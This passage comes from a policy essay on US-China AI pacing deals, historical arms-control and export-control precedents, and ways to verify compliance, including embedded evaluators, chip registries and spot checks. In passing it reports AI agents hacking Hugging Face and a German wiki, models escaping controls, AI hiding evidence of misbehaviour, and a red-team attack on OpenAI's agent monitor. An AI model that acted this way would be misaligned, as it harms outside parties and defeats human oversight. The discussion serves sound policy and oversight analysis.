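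*America First* starts from a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of how much different factors contributed to Moonshot's models, though nobody knows the true shares. It argues that if the estimate is roughly right, coordinated pacing in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere too. It also points out that companies can slow their public releases without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. That would preserve the lead by depriving followers of models to copy, but it would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens before release. China also couldn't pull ahead by copying. It would have to do its own research, where its shortage of chips would hurt most.

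Most safety rules use up a lead slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If that means a loss of speed, a six-month lead would last 25 to 50 years. The United States therefore doesn't need a longer lead or a treaty before it requires testing and incident reports. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, but his warning applies only to measures much more drastic than these.

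### Lessons from CoCom

American governments have tried before to keep a rival behind by restricting its imports. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members kept a common list of technologies they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machinery.

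CoCom's export controls probably slowed the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a history of the regime that draws lessons for China, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls. He thought controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. But Mountain was judging his own programme, and the CIA revealed soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets apply integrated circuits to weapons faster than expected. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of how the Soviets acquired Western technology, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

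The effect of the CoCom controls is hard to separate from the weakness of the Soviet economy. The Soviet Union obtained a lot of Western technology through smuggling, spying and purchases in third countries, but its factories were bad at copying and spreading it. Chinese companies are good at both. If Soviet inefficiency caused much of the delay that people credit to CoCom, similar controls should delay China less.

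Keeping the allies united was also difficult. CoCom's list grew over the decades, which gave members more trade to lose and more reasons to cheat. In 1987, American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the milling machines used to make them. Washington's attempts to enforce its rules on foreign companies caused repeated crises with its allies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that cooperation will be harder this time, because the allies trade far more with China than they did with the Soviet Union and feel less threatened by China.

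Chung, in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, reads the same history more favourably and wants a "CoCOM 2.0" of chipmaking countries that share intelligence about smugglers. In both accounts, CoCom slowed Soviet access to technology. They differ on whether anyone could repeat this with tolerable downsides, and the longer history is more convincing on that question because Chung doesn't address the allies' quarrels. But advanced chips are easier to restrict than machine tools were under CoCom, because the United States and a few partners control almost every critical step in making the chips.

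CoCom is also relevant to the companies' requests for both export controls and international safety standards. It operated throughout the period in which Washington and Moscow negotiated their nuclear treaties, so export controls don't rule out safety agreements with the same rival. But the Soviet Union could build missiles without buying them from the West, whereas the United States now restricts China's supply of the chips that an agreement on the pace of AI development would cover.

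### What the chip controls have done so far

The current controls have kept China short of chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips on China's AI development "huge, really huge". But the controls have not kept Chinese models more than several months behind. Anthropic blames loopholes, but Kaplan's statement supports another explanation, that much of the progress comes from ideas, which are harder to keep inside a country than chips.

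A rule the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 may help to settle this. It closed the loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in foreign data centres. According to Rhodium Group, it also requires licences for sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. On 23 November the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other firms in the region. If Anthropic is right about the loopholes, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen noticeably during 2027.

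That test will work only if Washington enforces the rule. Rhodium cites reports that Commerce had earlier paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it, and had delayed the blacklisting for months. Chipmaking equipment is another weak point. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that China's new immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, aren't ready for production. But American and allied companies still service equipment in China, and Chiu says this speeds up work on the machines.

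### Trading chips for a slower pace

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, contains the most developed proposal for using the lead in negotiations. The legal site Lawfare published the article, and LawAI republished it. Goldstein and Salib had already opposed a race in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), when Amodei was citing DeepSeek's success as a reason for tighter controls.

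Goldstein and Salib call American efforts to hold China back "throttling", which includes chip controls, action against distillation and tighter security at American laboratories. They argue that Washington can't expect China to accept both throttling and a limit on the pace of AI, such as a ban on using AI to improve AI algorithms. If China refuses the ban, it can put all its resources into algorithms and may find a breakthrough that offsets America's advantage in chips. If it accepts the ban while the chip controls stay, it gives up its only chance of catching up. They conclude that signing would be strictly worse for China than competing without an agreement.

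Goldstein and Salib propose a trade in which China would agree to ban recursive self-improvement and the United States would give China access to the world's supply of chips on equal terms. China might then catch up with the United States or even overtake it. They accept this because they think neither country would sign an agreement that let the other pull far ahead in AI.

Goldstein and Salib do not want Washington to lift the chip controls first. They argue that restricting China's access to chips now increases American leverage, because access is worth more to a country that doesn't have it. They therefore agree with Anthropic that the controls should stay for now, but disagree about their purpose. They value the controls because the United States can offer to lift them in exchange for an agreement. They worry that trying to force China to accept permanent American supremacy would produce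 no lasting agreement.

China might have reason to accept a ban on recursive self-improvement even with the chip controls in place, because the ban would also bind the United States, which has more to lose from it. In Tadepalli's model, a country with ten times the compute moves 2.8 times as fast when people do the research and up to ten times as fast when AI does all of it. The United States would therefore be giving up its best chance of pulling far ahead, while China would be giving up only a slim chance of taking the lead. Beijing would also get some protection from an accident at an American laboratory, which Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests may be the AI danger it fears most. China would still be behind, however, and would ask for more than the ban.

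The offer also has practical problems. The United States can't take chips back once it has delivered them. If it discovered years later that China had broken the ban, it would already have lost the lead that would have let it survive the cheating. Washington could reduce this risk by releasing chips in instalments as China proved its compliance. Or it could rent computing power to Chinese companies through American cloud providers and cut them off if China cheated. Chung also recommends renting, but as a way to earn money from China without giving up control. Rented chips would be worth less to Beijing, especially after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June.

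Beijing may not want American chips enough to accept a limit on AI in exchange for them. When President Trump approved sales of high-end chips in December 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases and to exclude the chips from subsidy programmes, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Chinese AI companies want the chips, but their government also wants a domestic chip industry, which needs customers. Equal access to the world's supply, including the most advanced chips, would be a much better offer than the H200, but Beijing might still fear becoming dependent on it.

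Washington has meanwhile been trading some of this bargaining power for other things. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume certain sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). In December it raised the share to 25% and allowed better chips. It also suspended for a year a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies, in exchange for China suspending its controls on rare earths. Chung objects to any such trade, arguing that it gives up a lasting advantage for a temporary one and makes allies less willing to cooperate. That objection is strong against trading chips for revenue, but weaker against trading them for a limit on the most dangerous kind of AI research, provided the United States could verify China's compliance.

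### Whether SALT I was a deal between equals

Goldstein and Salib support their proposal with the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, which they say "explicitly enshrined parity" by giving each side roughly the same number of weapons. That fairly describes the later treaties but not the first. In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One of them, the five-year Interim Agreement, let the Soviet Union keep many more missile launchers than the United States.

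| Launchers under the Interim Agreement | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Land-based, long-range** | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| **On submarines** | 656 | 740 |
| **Total** | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

Under the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement, either side could add submarine missile launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, if it retired the same number of older launchers. Counting land-based launchers as well, the Soviet total was about 38% higher than the American total.

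The United States could accept a treaty that gave the Soviet Union the higher number because it was ahead in things the treaty didn't limit. It had already begun putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile, which the Soviet Union did not test until 1973. It also had more than twice as many strategic warheads and several times as many long-range bombers, and its allies Britain and France had nuclear forces of their own.

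This suggests a deal doesn't need equal numbers. China might accept less compute than the United States if it gained something else it valued and the overall deal left it secure. But the American public didn't much like unequal numbers even when its own side was ahead overall. Congress responded in 1972 by asking that future treaties not leave the United States with lower levels of strategic forces than the Soviet Union, and the next agreement, SALT II, set equal ceilings.

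SALT I capped launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew for years while they observed the agreement. If an AI treaty capped only the compute in training runs, developers would likewise put their effort into algorithms, which Kaplan says have recently contributed more. This is a good reason to prefer Goldstein and Salib's ban on recursive self-improvement to a cap on compute alone, although officials would find the ban much harder to check.

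The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, did set equal limits, allowing each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors at each. The United States had better missile defence technology, and its programme had survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice president broke a tie. Nixon used the programme as a bargaining chip. This is the best Cold War precedent for a lead helping to produce an agreement, and it worked because the United States was willing to give up most of the programme.

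The years before SALT I support the view that a lead makes agreement harder. In January 1964, President Johnson proposed that both countries freeze their strategic nuclear forces. The Soviet Union, which had far fewer long-range missiles, refused. It agreed to formal talks only after a large build-up, and by the time they began in November 1969, it had roughly caught up in land-based missiles. The timing doesn't prove that the Soviets were waiting for parity, because other things had also changed. For example, satellites had made it easier to count launchers without inspectors. But the timing is what one would expect if the Soviets were unwilling to accept a freeze while they were behind.

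Chinese officials may draw a different lesson from this history. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Nuclear treaties didn't cause the Soviet collapse, but Chinese officials will probably bring it up if anyone offers those treaties as a model.

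### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats this modest agreement as a starting point for wider cooperation. Neither side had to give anything up, since neither was planning to let AI make that decision.

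AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponization and runaway AI as the main risks. The two sides planned a ministerial dialogue for September, shortly before Xi was due in the United States. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Amodei had called for a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

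Each side prepared a narrow agenda. The Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks by AI, and suggested that laboratories in both countries police themselves and share information. They also wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, said that the talks should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and that the United States should first show that its rules worked on its own companies. The Center for American Progress took these conditions as a signal from the Chinese government.

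The first condition is hard to meet while Washington treats the lead itself as a security matter. Anthropic treats chips, distillation and the speed of American research as security questions, while CCTV would presumably classify most of them as competition. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States had already met much of the second condition. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that China wouldn't join one, which also leaves some room for a mutual arrangement.

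The Center for American Progress asked the U.S. and Chinese governments for five things: an emergency channel, a shared definition of a genuine threat, a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. Axios reported that, after the September summit, the United States announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel closely matches the first request, and the dialogue could become a working group on pacing if both sides wanted one. Neither the channel nor the dialogue requires developers in either country to test models, delay them or limit their use.

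Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would extend the 2024 accord well beyond nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement.

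According to a December column by Thorbecke, China's account of the Shenzhen meeting said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used the same words earlier in the year at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the phrase probably restates Chinese policy and is not a concession that Trump won. It is vague enough to cover a ban on autonomous weapons, a limit on recursive self-improvement or no specific commitment.

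The Shenzhen meeting provides a little evidence that chip export controls don't prevent talks or an incident channel. Xi met Trump and discussed AI even though Commerce had issued its November rule, the largest tightening of Trump's second term, days before Trump left for Shenzhen. But no public account of the September and November meetings mentions an American offer to relax the controls in return for a limit on AI development, or a Chinese offer to accept such a limit. The United States has traded access to chips for revenue and rare earths but has not yet tried to trade it for safety, so the record of 2026 can't show what China would accept in return.

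## Whether compliance can be checked

If the United States traded chips for a Chinese limit on AI research, it would need to know whether China was keeping to the limit, and China would want the same assurance about American laboratories. Inspectors could already confirm fairly well that a developer had tested a model before releasing it, and they would have some chance of detecting a very large training run. But nobody can yet reliably measure how far AI has automated a company's research, even from inside the company.

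### What inspectors would have to confirm

| Promise | What inspectors must confirm | How a cheat might escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on a use, such as making biological weapons** | Nobody uses a capable model for this purpose | Run an open-weight or stolen model on a few private machines |
| **Test before release** | The developer tested the model it released, and the test showed what the model can do | Keep the model for internal use |
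| **Limit on training** | No training run anywhere used more compute than allowed | Train in a hidden data centre, or pass off training as work for customers |
| **Limit on automated research** | AI did no more of the research than allowed, or a new model waited long enough before joining in | Pass off research as ordinary programming |

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so inspectors are unlikely to catch a forbidden use directly. They could instead check precautions, such as whether a company's models refuse to help with biological weapons. The Institute for Progress suggests companies could also prove they kept certain virology data out of training. Neither check stops someone who has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model.

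A promise to test a model before release is the easiest to check, because inspectors can test the released model again. But testing the model alone may understate what it can do. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face points out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

A large training run leaves physical traces, such as heavy power use. The 32,000 H100 chips that could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes. Automated research is harder to spot. Agents working on a company's next model write code and run experiments much as they do for paying customers, and on the same chips, so inspectors would have to know what the work was for to tell the difference.

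They would also have to detect cheating quickly. If automation let a cheater advance four times as fast as an honest rival, three months of undetected cheating would put it nine months further ahead of where it would otherwise be, which is more than the American lead over China.

A waiting period is much easier to check than the share of research that AI does. To confirm that a company had waited 60 days before using a new model for research, an evaluator would need only the date the model was ready and the date of its first use. The company could falsify its logs or dispute what counts as a new model, but the evaluator would still know what to look for.

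### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

According to EconoTimes, six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

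Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, who work for the government and can stay even if the bank wants them to leave. Bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, so the public seldom learns what they found. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything or stay if Anthropic wants it to leave.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too dependent on Anthropic's permission and too close to the industry. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a building that also houses some of them. But METR can afford to grow. In August, it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

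The first results suggest that METR is willing to embarrass the company it is assessing. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

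METR also found that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public, which no outsider could have discovered without access. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its work considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

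But METR's estimate was too imprecise to enforce a limit. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. If a treaty had forbidden developers to go more than twice as fast as before, METR could not have said whether Anthropic was complying. The benchmark figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Asking the staff doesn't solve the problem either, since METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's survey of its own researchers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

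METR saw much more than it could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Dropping the check was more serious than the redactions because it left METR with no conclusion to report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures of AI progress and says embedded evaluators will monitor all three.

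METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. A law guaranteeing access would reduce that risk, and Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

METR has also worked inside other companies. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not confirmed this. Unlike METR, the outside auditors in the White House accord do not have to publish what they find.

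In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that it is too early to talk about verification because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants evaluators to produce and publish much more evidence first, so that scientists can develop standards worth checking. This is a good argument about claims that a model is safe, but it applies less to a promise to wait 14 days, which an evaluator can check without determining how dangerous the model is.

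### Incident reports

Incident reports need no new technology. Developers tell governments when a model escapes its controls or breaks into another system, and the United States and China have announced a channel for such warnings. But a company can report only the incidents it notices, and it may keep quiet about those, as OpenAI did about the agents that hijacked a German wiki.

Even evaluators have to search for incidents. In August, METR (2026) said it had scanned its own evaluations for agents that had hacked outsiders and had so far found no evidence. In October it warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. Incident reports may persuade governments that AI development needs a limit, but a developer could break that limit for a year without having an accident.

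### Counting chips and watching data centres

Inspectors outside a company can count its chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global registry that tracks advanced chips from the factory to their users. Sellers would have to identify their customers and check where the chips were after the sale. Governments could probably register new chips, because so few companies make them. Chips already sold would be harder to find, especially those smuggled to China.

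An American registry would also miss Huawei's chips unless China cooperated. IFP wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, partly so that American companies make nearly all the world's AI chips and know who buys them. The controls would make counting chips easier if they worked, but harder if they led China to make more of its own.

IFP would have intelligence agencies use satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, informants and supply-chain records to find undeclared data centres. It expects governments to depend heavily on these methods if they make a deal soon. The methods may reveal a large data centre, but they provide much less information about what its owner is computing.

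Hidden training will also become easier as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, a model that needs 32,000 H100s today would need about 3,600 in two years. IFP thinks the gain may be at least tenfold a year, in which case 320 would be enough, and they would fit in an ordinary building. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the compute limit as algorithms improve, but a lower limit would bring many more harmless data centres under inspection.

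Inspectors who count chips can also miss faster progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so an inspector who tracked only training compute would not have noticed it.

### Checking what the chips do

Power meters could also help inspectors judge, without seeing the data, whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers, since the two tend to draw power in different patterns. But an owner might disguise the pattern. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, can also make the two harder to distinguish because it mixes both kinds of work.

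Spot checks are harder to cheat. The owner declares what each job did, and inspectors or an automatic system rerun a small random sample to see whether the results match. Suppose they rerun 1% of jobs and can recognise any false declaration. If a forbidden project takes 300 jobs, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, compared with about 40% if it takes 50. Spot checks could therefore work well against projects that take many jobs, but only in data centres that inspectors know about.

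Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose building limits into the chips themselves. A chip might stop after a set number of operations until its owner obtained a new licence, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. They admit that such hardware is not ready. Even if it were, millions of chips without it would remain in use for years. China would also be reluctant to rely on chips that a foreign authority could stop.

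IFP writes that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and that most promising methods have no working prototype yet. Power meters and spot checks look closest to being useful, because they don't require a new generation of chips. IFP warns that without better methods, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. If inspectors can tell only whether a data centre is running, the only restriction governments can agree on is switching it off.

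### Agreement without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the U.S. and China can make a deal without trusting each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development must slow or stop when the signs appear, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs might include AI doing much more research by itself, models trying to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in computing.

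Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be too risky to be worthwhile. In the earlier game where each company loses 10 in an accident, a company gains 0.95 by racing while its rival paces. A penalty of 1 is enough to deter this if inspectors always catch it. The penalty must be about 2 if they catch it half the time, and almost 10 if they catch it one time in ten.

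No court can fine China or the United States, so the penalty for breaking an agreement would usually be that the other side also started racing or stopped delivering chips. That works only if the penalty comes before the violator is too far ahead for it to matter. Weak inspection may therefore be enough for a ban on biological weapons, which would gain a violator little, but not for a limit on automated research, where a violator could build a large lead before being caught.

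Because American companies are ahead, they would probably reach most of Wagman's warning signs first. If only the company that reached a sign had to stop, China could use the time to catch up. If everyone had to stop, China would have to do so because of a danger in an American laboratory. Without access to both countries' laboratories, inspectors could see few of the signs other than the jump in computing. Wagman herself says that evaluators inside companies don't solve the problem between rival states.

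Muhammad Amir is more pessimistic in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for setting red lines but a poor one for enforcing them. "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor," he writes, because a weapons programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas AI depends on data, algorithms, chips and talent spread across the world.

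Amir overstates the difference for frontier training, which still requires large data centres and chips from very few factories. Nuclear inspection can also fail, as it did before 1991, when Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while its declared sites passed inspection. But nuclear inspectors have a stable target. They look for missing plutonium in amounts of about 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount doesn't fall by a factor of three or ten each year, as the computing needed for a given AI capability may. Amir's objection is therefore stronger for the future than for the present, and strongest for research on algorithms, which may need no unusual facility.

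He would focus on rules that help a country whether or not its rivals follow them, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force and keeping crisis lines open. The two governments would not need to inspect each other, but these rules would not slow AI development.

### Preparing before there is a deal

IFP wants the US government to develop ways to check compliance with a limit in case it needs one, but doesn't ask the country to slow down now. CAISI would lead a consortium with industry to fund verification methods and let researchers test them on real hardware, which could cost tens of millions of dollars. The consortium would also coordinate construction of a data centre where outsiders could verify the work.

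IFP's best idea is a competition in which teams from AI companies or national institutes would run small clusters of chips under mock agreements. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. Real governments would have strong reasons to tamper with any monitoring system, so designers should find its weaknesses before a treaty depends on it.

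IFP proposes that Washington and Beijing use the dialogue they announced in September to discuss guidelines for automated research, the verification methods each side might accept, and whether the two countries or a third party should do the checking. It also wants the international network of AI institutes to work on common methods with non-member countries, including China. A purely bilateral system would leave gaps because companies from both countries use data centres elsewhere.

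These are modest requests, and neither country would have to slow down to meet them. But seven of IFP's 23 recommendations, including tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, are meant to extend the American lead. China could reasonably join the technical talks anyway, since it would learn how the United States might check an agreement and would not have to sign one.

### Keeping a lead secret

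Part of a company's lead consists of secrets, which inspectors may have to see. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a company showing why its research has sped up may have to reveal the methods responsible.

The problem is worst for a limit on automated research. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from rogue AI agents in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It said that redactions had not affected its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. When METR later studied the pace of research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the best evidence. The country with better methods also has more to lose from mutual inspection, so the United States may be more reluctant than China to open its laboratories.

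Evaluators who know a company's secrets become targets. METR had two security incidents in spring 2026, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. It uses six levels of confidentiality, and METR (2026) says that staff working with unreleased models discuss them only by codename. These are sensible precautions against leaks by careless staff, but a Chinese intelligence service would be much harder to defend against.

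Redaction is a crude way to protect secrets because it also hides evidence from the public. METR limited the loss by insisting on the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers know where they have to rely on METR's judgement. An American company might accept that judgement, but the Chinese government would be very unlikely to, because METR is an American nonprofit.

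Other designs would let inspectors learn only whether a developer had complied. In the 1990s, American and Russian scientists worked on devices that could measure a sealed container of weapons material and display only pass or fail. IFP describes several equivalents for AI. Secure hardware could confirm a fact about a computing job without revealing the data, and spot checks could compare results while keeping the job hidden from human inspectors.

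The most ambitious equivalent is an AI inspector that would examine a company's private records, report whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. It might be able to judge what a research project was for, which power meters can't do. But each country would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and that it would report honestly on other AI systems, which today's developers can't guarantee about their own models.

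## What industry-written safety rules achieved in other fields

Inspectors are useful only if there are rules worth checking and someone can punish violators. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to write such rules through their planned standards authority, without federal backing and so far without a way to enforce them. Companies in other dangerous fields have written their own safety rules for decades, with mixed results. Nuclear operators got each other's executives fired. Chemical companies that signed a pollution code then polluted more than similar companies that hadn't signed.

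### Nuclear operators who grade each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that owned other American reactors concluded that one more accident at any plant could close them all. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the institute, takes its title from a utility executive's description of their situation.

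INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team of around 20, many of them on loan from other utilities. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks and then spends two weeks on site. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Its criteria are meant to exceed the legal minimum set by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to *NRC’s Relationship With INPO*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

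Once a year the utilities' chief executives meet in private and see everyone's grades. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes an executive from Rees's book who called the practice "management by embarrassment". In the executive's account, the best utilities got praise and a plaque, while those graded four or five sat through a frank discussion of their problems.

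INPO can also rely on others to impose harsher penalties. The industry's mutual insurer charges lower premiums to utilities with better INPO grades, and would probably stop covering a utility that left INPO. INPO reports serious problems to the NRC, which can shut a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from 1984 onwards, including employees asleep on the job. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

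INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found that inspectors were softening their criticism because chief executives were nervous about who might read a blunt report. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, who later became its chief executive, thought this made discussions more candid. This is a problem for evaluators such as METR, whose right to publish is one of their main protections against capture by AI companies. INPO could do without publicity because the NRC was inspecting the same plants, but if METR stopped publishing, hardly anyone outside Anthropic would know what it had found.

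American reactors became much safer. According to the NRC, plants in 2007 had to activate their safety systems about a tenth as often as in 1985, and workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its 1985 level. But every American plant belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat Three Mile Island as the start of a sudden and permanent tightening of the NRC's own regulation. Taylor and Wolak add that operators merged, and that new pricing rules rewarded plants for running without interruption. They cite *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), which found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell most at the plants where it had been highest. Peer pressure on the worst plants and stricter regulation would both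 have this effect.

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led operators to try the same thing internationally. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). An INPO executive describes WANO's purpose as sharing best practices and lessons learned in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026). Chinese operators are also members. WANO is therefore the best precedent for American and Chinese AI companies reviewing each other's safety practices and reporting accidents to each other.

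The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a weaker precedent for limiting what AI companies build. American and Soviet plants did not compete for customers, and neither country lost a military advantage by explaining how to run a civilian reactor safely. WANO also has no worldwide regulator or insurer to back it. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan was a WANO member when the plant's reactors melted down in 2011. WANO then decided to review plants every four years instead of about every six.

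Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Another, Oklo, which has Altman's backing, hoped to join. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly because its chair considered the industry's own safety culture strong. The NRC is thus relying more on INPO just as companies outside it enter the business. The planned AI standards authority would start with the same problem, because its founders don't expect Meta to take part at first.

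### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry responded the next year with a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and required every member to join. The American version had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could have met the pollution code by using less paper in its offices.

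Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American plants must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

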